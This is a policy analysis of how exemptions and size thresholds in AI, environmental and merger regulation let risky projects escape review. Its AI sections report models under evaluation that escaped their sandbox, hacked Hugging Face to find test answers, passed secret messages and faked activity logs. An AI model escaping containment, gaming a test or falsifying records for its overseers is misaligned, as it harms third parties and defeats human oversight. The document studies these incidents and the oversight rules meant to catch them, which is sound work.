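As a partial safeguard, environmental agencies check for extraordinary circumstances, which can take a single project out of its exempt class. The main AI exemptions have a weak version of this check or none.

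### Open-weight models

The federal framework of August 2026 exempts open-weight models made by US companies, according to Hess, but the government's reasons aren't public. The industry has argued publicly for leaving open models alone. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies signed a letter in late July urging the government not to ban them. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed, OpenAI and Google joined later, and Anthropic did not sign. A company could consistently oppose a ban and still accept testing before release, which is a much smaller step.

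The innovation argument is that startups, universities and security teams can build on an open model without permission and run it on their own machines. Open models can also help defenders, as a Chinese one did when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Supporters can add that a review that delays American open models wouldn't delay Chinese ones.

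Open models trail closed ones by months, which also gives the exemption some support. Perrigo put the common estimate of the gap in July at three to six months. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for hacking.

During those months, companies can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". Attackers can also already download capable Chinese open models, so an American open model that is no better at hacking adds little danger. Where that is true, it is a fairly good reason to exempt the American model.

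But the argument depends on facts that the exemption gives nobody a reason to check. An American open model could be better at hacking than any Chinese one. A six-month lag is reassuring only if the closed models of six months ago were harmless. Epoch AI estimates that open models will match the hacking skills of July's best public models in about January or February 2027. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those its own models had in the July incident.

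Mistakes with open models are also much harder to undo. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's two most advanced models in June, Anthropic could withdraw them, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Perrigo notes that users can sometimes remove the safeguards as well. If officials could test only ten models a year before release, it would make sense to start with the ones they could never recall, but the federal exemption leaves those out.

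Other governments have set different rules for open models. California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. The EU's AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. That exception works much like an extraordinary circumstance, since it removes the exemption from a model in an otherwise exempt class once that model is powerful enough to be a concern.

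### Models that never leave the company

Many AI rules apply in full only when a developer releases a model. The federal framework seeks access to models shortly before release, so a model that a company keeps for itself would not normally be reviewed. In California, a developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, which doesn't include giving it to an outside tester.

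There are sensible reasons to exempt unreleased models. They have no customers to mislead or injure. Their abilities keep changing during training, so a review could be out of date before anyone reads it. Companies also train many experimental models that they never release, and a regulator who reviewed each one would have little time for the models that reach the public. Safety testing needs some freedom too, because to measure how well a model can hack, researchers have to switch off the filters that normally stop it.

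All of these reasons assume that a model inside a company can't do much harm outside it, which proved wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of several models in an isolated environment, with reduced safeguards. Without being told to, the models escaped to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

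OpenAI (2026) described the model that did most of this as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release and has since deactivated. A rule that applies only from release would never have required a review of this model, however dangerous it became.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. A team at OpenAI had already seen models reach the internet without permission in late May. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that after another alert on 27 June, staff decided the evaluation could continue. If an outside reviewer had been following the project, they might have asked harder questions after the May warning.

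California does not exempt internal use completely. A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. But this reporting duty covers only assessments the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a developer has a reason to assess less if its reporting duties depend on its own assessments and the law sets no minimum for those assessments.

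Three months is also a long time in AI development. OpenAI began the relevant reinforcement learning runs in May and June and had shut the model down by 28 July, so the whole episode could begin and end between two quarterly summaries.

### Why California's law was not triggered

OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, and accounts differ on why SB 53 didn't require a report. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blames the compute threshold. OpenAI later asked California to extend the law to models in training, which suggests the law didn't apply because of the models' stage of development. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

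Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The act's wording, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), best fits Snow's explanation. The act requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models.

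| Kind of incident | Did the July hack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, resulting in death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, the damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

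Only the rule on deception could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions and found it uncertain whether each was met. They couldn't tell from public reports whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception.

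The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, which is narrower than KQED suggests. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, so the exclusion probably didn't apply.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the July hack far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and they note that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm somewhat. One counterargument is that the act's own definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On the evidence published since 26 August, 16 days after Snow testified, a lawyer could make a respectable case that OpenAI had to report the hack.

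The model's stage of development did not by itself exempt it. The duty to report incidents applies whether or not a model has been deployed, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

The reporting duty may also not have applied because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved, but that doesn't establish how much compute either model took to train. If both were below the threshold, McCandlish is right that the law didn't cover them, and it wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the incident even if people had been hurt.

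A model's stage of training can also affect whether it meets the compute threshold. Under the act, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ FLOP, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that amount. Halfway through a run of 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, the model has used 7.5×10²⁵ FLOP and arguably isn't a frontier model yet.

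The definition of a reportable incident is the best-supported explanation, and the compute threshold is a possible second one. California Governor Newsom's response also points to the definition. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, he asked for advice on changing it to include loss-of-control incidents, and specifically the recently reported ones.

Officials might have learned little even from a mandatory report. The act requires the reporting form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI's voluntary account was far longer, but the company set the limits of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the first warnings came in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the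 problem.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, as SB 53 does. Wiener has an obvious interest in this argument, and a yearly audit could easily have missed a prototype that existed for a few months. The ability to shut models down might have helped more, if OpenAI's staff had chosen to use it in June.

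State attorneys general have since tried to get information by other means. California's Rob Bonta announced an investigation. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, and Alabama issued a subpoena on 21 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the model. OpenAI did not release it, and that distinction is important under rules that depend on release. These investigations can force a company to hand over documents, but only after somebody has learned of something to investigate.

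### Research before market release

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act contains a broader exemption, which covers research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. Another provision excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Without these exemptions, a doctoral student could face the same paperwork as a company with a widely used product.

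Constantin reports that because of the Act's scope, Europe's incident reporting rules may not apply to the OpenAI model that did most of the hacking. The Article 2(8) exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception is meant for trials that a developer plans outside the laboratory. It probably doesn't apply here, even though the models ended up in a real company's systems, because their escape was unplanned.

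The Act's preamble gives a better argument for coverage, because it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even though it exempts some purely internal uses of other models. But a preamble can guide a court and can't override an article. Providers may have to notify the Commission during training, which would help with a model on its way to market, but a prototype that the company never intends to sell might not trigger any notice.

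### How much else got through?

Nobody knows how many incidents these exemptions have hidden, because the known cases come from companies that looked for them and chose to publish. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta also reported incidents. Reuters then linked OpenAI to an undisclosed case from May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

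The number of known incidents rose because people started looking for them. By November, the Governor of California was referring to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. We can't calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many tests the companies ran. Other developers' silence doesn't show that their models are safe, because they may have missed incidents or kept them private.

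The known cases also vary in seriousness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July hack the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified from its models. If no other company has had a worse case, exempt projects have so far caused data theft and costly repairs but no deaths. A model with the same abilities could do much more damage if it reached a hospital or a power company.

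### Proposals to narrow the exemptions

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

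This proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover a model that takes over its own developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents partly did, because no third party is involved. It also doesn't clearly cover an attack that shuts down a service without exposing data. Because the proposal concerns frontier models, it would presumably keep the 10²⁶ threshold, so a developer could still train an efficient model below that threshold with no legal duty to monitor it.

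Some people suspect a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the change would push costs onto smaller developers and could protect OpenAI with a regulatory "moat", though he also thinks such protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made much the same point about small companies when it opposed the law. The objection is weak while the threshold stays at 10²⁶ FLOP, since few startups train models that large.

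OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By 18 August the company had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned run on hold. It did so partly because of Astra, an upcoming model that may have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

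OpenAI has since gone further than its request to California. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI benefits from the exemption for training, but it has in effect said that training needs its own check. For now OpenAI carries out that check itself, and its staff also decided in June that the evaluation could go on.

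Arnold and Llerena would rather widen the reporting duty than require a review of every experiment. Developers would report model theft and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, along with surprising abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. They could file most of this periodically and in confidence, which would keep costs down and let staff deal with emergencies first. This suits early research because officials wouldn't have to predict which experiments will go wrong. But developers would still have to notice an incident before they could report it, and OpenAI took weeks to understand the incident it had.

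California's Government Operations Agency proposed the broadest change on 18 November, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report that Newsom's order had requested. It recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The testing requirement would end the exemption by stage. The agency also recommends wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Johnson (2026) says in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

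The recommendations aren't law, and their scope is undecided. Governor Newsom's announcement, in which he promised standards for "all AI companies", also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models". Legislators would have to decide what counts as powerful, and a compute threshold would again miss capable models trained with less compute. The state will also need people to do the testing, and his order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving independent verification organisations.

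Open-weight models would still be a problem under these rules. California could order OpenAI to shut down a prototype on its own servers, but a shutdown order to the developer of an open model would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded. The state would have to test open models before their release.

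## How do applicants keep a project below the threshold?

Exemptions for open-weight or unreleased models apply whatever the developer intends, but applicants who know where a threshold is can also stay below it deliberately. For example, an Irish builder planning 520 homes would need an assessment report, which is compulsory above 500. The builder could avoid the report by dropping the 20 homes nearest a stream, which would make the estate slightly less harmful. The builder could also build all 520 and avoid the report by arguing that 20 of the units don't count as homes, or by applying for 400 homes this year and 120 next year.

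In each case the planning authority receives an application below the threshold, but only the first change reduces harm. The second shrinks the estate only on paper, and the third is project splitting, which planners also call salami-slicing. An official who sees only the number of homes can't tell the three apart, and neither can a researcher who studies the files later.

### How economists measure avoidance

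When a rule applies only to projects at or above a fixed size, some applicants choose a size just below it. Economists call the resulting excess of projects "bunching". Kleven's review, *Bunching* (2016), describes how economists first used it to study how people respond to taxes and now apply it to regulation, education and welfare programmes.

To estimate bunching, a researcher counts projects in narrow size bands and fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. The curve gives an estimate of how many projects each band near the threshold would contain if there were no rule. Here is an invented example for the 500-home threshold:

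| Homes in the estate | Expected without the rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 426–450 | 38 | 38 |
| 451–475 | 36 | 36 |
| 476–500 | 34 | 58 |
| 501–525 | 32 | 14 |
| 526–550 | 30 | 24 |
| 551–575 | 28 | 28 |

The band just below the threshold has 24 more estates than expected (71% more), and the two bands just above it have 24 fewer. About 39% of the 62 estates expected to have between 501 and 550 homes seem to have moved below the threshold.

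The expected counts are only as accurate as the curve used to estimate them. Builders may also choose 500 because it is a round number, so it helps to have data from before the rule existed. The method can also easily miss split projects. If a builder divides a 900-home estate into two applications for 450, both fall well below the threshold, outside the range where anyone is looking for a spike.

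### Hog farms, solar farms and dams

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its manure rules for large livestock farms. For farms that raise hogs to market weight, the stricter rules start at 2,500 animals. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) compared the farm censuses of 2002 and 2007. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly across the 2,500 mark, but by 2007 it changed sharply there. Sneeringer and Key estimated that 8% of the farms near the threshold that might have come under the rules had stayed just below it, and up to 23% in some states. The threshold was 2,500 in both years, so the stricter rules are the likely cause.

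English solar farms show a more extreme pattern. Until the end of 2025, a solar farm above 50 megawatts needed consent from central government instead of the local council. Solar Energy UK's *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024) counted 174 solar farms, built or planned, at 49.9 megawatts and none between 50 and 99.9. Solar Energy UK is a trade body that wanted a higher threshold, but its count is consistent with figures from the property firm Savills in IPE Real Assets, which put only 12 of 1,844 projects since 2010 above 50 megawatts. Developers who stayed below the threshold avoided a slower procedure but still needed the council's approval.

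Battery storage had the same threshold, and developers produced the spike just below it in at least two ways. According to Energy-Storage.news' *UK planning law changes could help mega-projects clear ‘significant hurdle’*, companies told the government that developers had capped some projects at 49.9 megawatts and split others into several projects of that size. Capping reduces the total capacity and splitting doesn't, but the resulting projects look identical on a chart of project sizes.

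The solar threshold has since moved to 100 megawatts, effective 31 December 2025, as Shanks (2025) told Parliament in *Solar Power* when he was an energy minister. If projects start to cluster at 99.9 megawatts and the old cluster fades, the change in threshold will almost certainly be the cause.

India exempts hydropower plants below 25 megawatts from environmental impact assessment, according to IndiaSpend's *Small Hydro Projects In The Northeast Ignore Environmental Risks, Local Voices*. The threshold seems fairly arbitrary, since the Centre for Science and Environment's *Green Norms for Green Energy* found no available justification for it and cites a 1982 document that put the limit for small hydropower at 15 megawatts. Developers have an obvious reason to build at 24 megawatts, but it is unproven whether many do. To find out, someone would have to count the plants by capacity, as Sneeringer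 and Key counted hog farms by size.

### Splitting one project into several

Evidence on project splitting comes mostly from court cases and interviews, because researchers first have to decide which applications belong together. In *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, Enríquez de Salamanca (2016) reviewed legislation, case law, practice and earlier research, mainly from Spain, and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. This is an expert's judgement, not a measured rate. He also found that developers split projects in different ways and for different reasons, only one of which is to avoid assessment. For example, a builder might have the money for only the first half of an estate and hope to borrow for the rest later.

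For the master's dissertation *Examining ‘Salami-Slicing’ in Environmental Impact Assessment*, Ghirxi (2023) interviewed ten people in Malta, including officials, consultants, developers and environmental campaigners, about splitting projects to stay below the threshold. They discussed how to tell splitting from legitimate phasing and what allows it to happen, including developers' resistance to assessment, weak public participation and political influence. Ten interviews on a small island can suggest causes but can't show how common each one is.

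British courts ask whether a development is in reality an integral part of an inevitably larger one. The law firm Brodies describes a case about a "bridge to nowhere", built over a railway to open up land for future housing. It had no connecting road on either side, so it was useless on its own. The planning authority and the High Court treated the bridge as a separate project, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. In another case, a court decided that a waste-water pumping station was not part of a large housing development because it would serve other developments too. Judges disagreed even about the bridge, so a junior planning officer will struggle to judge most applications.

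In 2013 the Australian company Global Petroleum applied for four permits to explore for oil and gas in adjacent areas of seabed off southern Italy. Each area was slightly smaller than 750 square kilometres, the most that Italian law allowed in one permit. The region of Puglia argued that the four applications were one project. In *Regione Puglia* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law lets one company hold several such permits, as long as the authorities also assess the combined effect of its projects. The lawyer Stangl, in *‘Salami Slicing’ of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*, interprets the judgment to mean that splitting a project to fit national size limits is not unlawful in itself.

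The 750-square-kilometre limit capped the area of each permit and didn't determine whether a project needed an environmental review. All four surveys went through an environmental assessment. The company planned to search for oil by firing compressed air at the seabed, which can harm marine life, and Puglia was concerned that four separate assessments might each consider only a quarter of the noise. The judges said officials have to add up the effects whether Global Petroleum split its project on purpose or had good technical reasons for four permits, so no one has to prove what the company intended.

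In *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022) draw on Greek and EU case law to propose criteria that would create a rebuttable presumption of splitting. An authority would treat applications that meet the criteria as one project unless the developer showed otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the plans, although some honest developers would have to pay lawyers to show that their projects are separate. Enríquez de Salamanca recommends explicit bans on splitting and case-by-case screening in place of thresholds, which would leave applicants no fixed number to stay below.

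A few AI rules already work against splitting. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates towards its $500 million threshold, so a developer can't get below it by moving sales to a sister company.

### What happened when a threshold rose

Researchers studying avoidance usually have to guess what applicants would have done without the screening, but a change in American merger law came close to an experiment. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the federal government and wait while officials check whether it would harm competition. Small deals are exempt. In 2001 Congress abruptly raised the notification threshold from about $10–15 million to $50 million.

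In *Stealth Consolidation*, the economist Wollmann (2019) studied deals that needed notification before 2001 but not afterwards. He compared them with deals large enough to need it throughout, and compared mergers between direct competitors with other mergers, which are less likely to harm competition. Notifications fell by 70% overall, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply relative to other mergers among the newly exempt deals, but not among the larger ones.

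Wollmann attributes nearly all of the increase in mergers between competitors to companies responding to the weaker check. Before 2001, competitors didn't propose mergers they expected officials to block, so the review prevented deals that left no record. An agency that wants to raise a threshold therefore can't conclude that the change is safe just because few past projects in the range it would exempt were harmful. Applicants chose those projects knowing that someone would check them, and without the check, a larger share could be harmful.

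Companies also became more secretive. Wollmann reports in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that by 2011, deals with undisclosed prices had risen nearly 50% relative to deals with published ones. He thinks companies kept quiet partly to avoid the attention of officials, who can still challenge an exempt merger if they hear about it.

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) also found bunching, with about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification thresholds. These deals tended to have contract terms that leave room to state a lower price, such as payments that depend on later results. Such terms make the deal smaller only on paper, because the buyer gets the same company whatever the stated price.

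Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) pointed out that Wollmann's data couldn't show that the extra mergers were anticompetitive, as he had acknowledged himself. Two small rivals may merge so they can run one warehouse instead of two. Later research has largely answered this objection. Kepler and colleagues found that profit margins and product prices rose after the deals just below the threshold, both at the buyers and at their competitors.

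The most direct evidence of harm comes from dialysis clinics, which patients with kidney failure visit several times a week. A town may have only two clinics, each worth $3–5 million, which is low enough that one can buy the other without notifying anybody. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann examined roughly 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them exempt. Officials made the companies sell clinics in close to 90% of the notified deals that would have left a town with very little competition, but in close to none of the similar exempt deals. After exempt deals that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

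Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger would have been worth $2.1 billion, mostly because companies wouldn't have attempted the worst deals. The estimated cost to the government is $10 million, which excludes the companies' compliance costs. The estimate depends on a model of how companies would have behaved, and dialysis is an unusually good case for review because the markets are tiny and patients can die.

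A project below the threshold can do harm even if nobody tried to keep it there, though. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied exempt mergers whose size the companies probably couldn't have manipulated, because the target's shares were publicly traded. Research spending and patenting still fell compared with mergers that officials knew about. A rule against avoidance wouldn't have caught these mergers, because they were too small to meet the threshold.

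A similar dispute involves AI companies. In March 2026 two US senators wrote to the chipmaker Nvidia about its deal with Groq, which makes chips for running AI models. Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that the companies didn't notify the government, apparently because the deal was structured this way. A federal rule lets officials look past the form of a deal if its purpose was to avoid notification. The senators suggested that this might be such a case, which is an allegation, not a finding. The deal does differ from a purchase, because the licence is non-exclusive and Groq can still license its technology to others.

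### Labels that kept AI models from outside scrutiny

There is much less evidence of avoidance in AI safety reviews. Economists can't run a bunching test on training compute, because there are few large models and developers rarely publish the figure. A developer that trains a model with just under 10²⁶ FLOP might be avoiding California's law, or might only have a limited budget or a more efficient training method. The evidence consists of a handful of cases, and the clearest ones date from 2025 and concern voluntary promises.

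OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). This argument has some merit, since a model is unlikely to add much danger if the company has already tested a stronger one and found it safe enough. But doing worse on many benchmarks doesn't rule out GPT-4.1 being better at some tasks. The label also depends on what else the company sells. A developer far ahead of its rivals could call everything except its best model "not frontier", including models stronger than anything its rivals have.

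Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company considered the model an "experimental" release, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Anyone could use the model free of charge, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google was advertising it as its most capable yet. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

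Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google later said that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. If so, the label delayed publication but didn't replace testing. That is less serious than releasing an untested model, but outsiders couldn't judge the tests during the first weeks people were using the model. Sixty British lawmakers later signed a letter asking Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.

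Neither label would work as well under California's SB 53, because the law defines which models and releases it covers. Its compute threshold applies whether or not the company has a stronger model, and a free public release counts as deployment even if the company calls it experimental.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The accusation concerns the Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI failed to meet a duty that applied to it, which is a different problem from keeping a model below a threshold.

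### Forms that an applicant can redo

A questionnaire has a threshold too, and the person filling it in can see the result before submitting it. Under the rules of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, a team can amend its project until every risk is rated low, which is usually less work than a full assessment.

Applicants can revise a project until its rating falls below the threshold. Often the government should want this, since a team that removes a risky function has made the system safer. But ratings depend on judgement, which varies. Suppose a risk is borderline, and an honest officer would rate it medium 70% of the time and low 30% of the time. If the team makes three cosmetic changes and the officer rates the project afresh after each one, the chance of at least one low rating is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Nobody has lied, and the system is as risky as it was at the start. The approving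 officer could catch this by asking for the first and last versions of the form and an account of what changed in the system itself.

The EU lets providers exempt their own systems from its high-risk rules, which creates a similar incentive. No misuse has been recorded yet, but the rules don't start until December 2027. If the EU database then shows a large share of providers relying on the same vague condition, it would be worth checking some of those systems at random.

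### When staying below the line reduces harm

Defenders of thresholds reasonably reply that a builder who drops 20 planned homes beside a stream to avoid writing a report has protected the stream without taking up a reviewer's time. American officials already accept this reasoning when they let a developer keep a categorical exclusion by changing the project to prevent harm.

The reply holds if the smaller project does less harm than the larger one would have done after a review. Suppose a hog farm's pollution is proportional to its herd, and the stricter rules cut that pollution by 7%. A farmer who planned for 2,600 hogs but keeps 2,499 to avoid the rules pollutes about 4% less than planned. The full herd would have polluted 7% less under the rules, so avoiding them made things slightly worse. Shrinking to 2,499 hogs reduces pollution more than complying does only for farmers who would otherwise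 have kept more than about 2,690. Bunching usually involves the projects closest to the threshold, which have the least to cut.

The 7% is roughly what researchers found in Iowa. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) linked records of hog farms to pollution monitors downstream. After the 2003 rules, ammonia in the water fell by 6–8% downstream of the large farms but rose downstream of the mid-sized farms, which were exempt, and there was little discernible effect on water quality overall. Chen explains in Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025) that the rules encouraged many small and mid-sized farms to enter the industry below the cutoff. Even if each of those farmers kept a modest herd, the hogs were still in Iowa, on farms with looser rules. So the reply also fails when the discouraged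 activity moves to other projects below the threshold.

This weakens a standard argument for size thresholds, which Sneeringer and Key (2010) set out in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*. If a few big farms raise most of the animals, a threshold can cover most production while officials deal with only a few farmers. The argument is sound when the rule starts, but the threshold gives farmers a reason to shift production below it.

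Keeping a project below the threshold does no good when the measured quantity has little to do with the harm. For example, lowering the stated price of a dialysis clinic doesn't help its patients. Staying below a training compute threshold helps only if the developer ends up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler expected that this would normally happen, but more efficient training has made it less reliable.

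Some AI projects would pass all of these tests. If the disability-claims system is narrowed to flag missing documents instead of ranking claimants, the agency avoids a full assessment and also removes the main reason for one. This holds unless someone adds the ranking back in a later update.

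## Why do small projects and updates add up to risks that no review sees?

If someone adds the ranking of claimants back into the disability-claims system, that is a single visible change, and an official who notices it can demand a review. Many harms come instead from several changes, none of which would prompt a review alone. Suppose a country requires a full review for digging up more than 50 hectares of bog, and ten companies each apply to dig up 40 hectares of the same 400-hectare bog. Each application is below the threshold, so the companies can destroy the whole bog without a full review. They may never have met, so they need not have deliberately split one project to avoid review. The official who checked the applications also followed the rule correctly, because it doesn't require anyone to check how much bog is left.

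A threshold that applies to each project separately doesn't limit their total. If the threshold is T, n projects just below it can add up to almost n × T, and n can be any number. Lawyers call the combined effect of such projects a cumulative impact.

### Peat and forestry in Ireland

The leading European case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Ireland* (1999). Irish law required an assessment for peat extraction on 50 hectares or more, new forests of more than 70 hectares, and land reclamation of 100 hectares or more. Smaller projects needed no assessment, wherever they were. The European Commission took Ireland to court and won on two grounds.

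Ireland's size thresholds did not account for location. Even a small project can do serious damage on a sensitive site. Planting trees on a living blanket bog, for example, destroys it. The judges pointed out that Ireland could have set different thresholds for different kinds of place. The thresholds also did not account for the combined effects of exempt projects. A country may exempt a whole class of projects only if their combined effects are unlikely to be significant.

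Machines had turned small-scale peat cutting in Ireland into an industry with at least 49 companies, but no peat extraction project had ever had an assessment, which Ireland did not deny. If each company had stayed just under the 50-hectare threshold, at 49 hectares, together they could have dug up 2,401 hectares without an assessment. At Clonfinane Bog, a company started digging in 1994 on an area below the threshold. By 1996, when somebody asked whether the work needed an assessment, it covered more than 50 hectares. In the Burren, a limestone landscape full of archaeological remains, a survey found 59 new clearings that averaged just over four hectares each, while the threshold there was 100 hectares.

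Ireland replied that the clearings covered about 250 of the Burren's 30,000 hectares, or less than 1%. But 31 of the 59 sites were in proposed heritage areas, and farmers had bulldozed holy wells and ancient field systems. Ireland also argued that the Commission hadn't proved that anyone had misused the thresholds. The judges said the Commission didn't have to, because the fault was in the wording of the law. That was sensible, because it is hard to collect evidence about projects that nobody reviews.

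For forestry, Ireland did keep a running total, counting an applicant's planting on adjacent land over the previous three years towards the 70-hectare threshold. This stopped a landowner from avoiding the threshold by planting a large forest in small pieces, but five neighbours could still plant 69 hectares each and stay below it.

The Commission lost the part of its case about sheep farming. It said that 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland were badly degraded because subsidised flocks had grown. The judges accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint, but held that the Commission hadn't shown that it was a "project". A farmer who buys twenty more sheep doesn't apply for anything, so officials have no application to screen.

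Ireland changed its rules after the judgment, but in June 2026 the Commission decided to take it to court again, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026). Significant peat cutting was continuing without planning permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares, and local authorities weren't enforcing the law.

### An exclusion for a million acres a year

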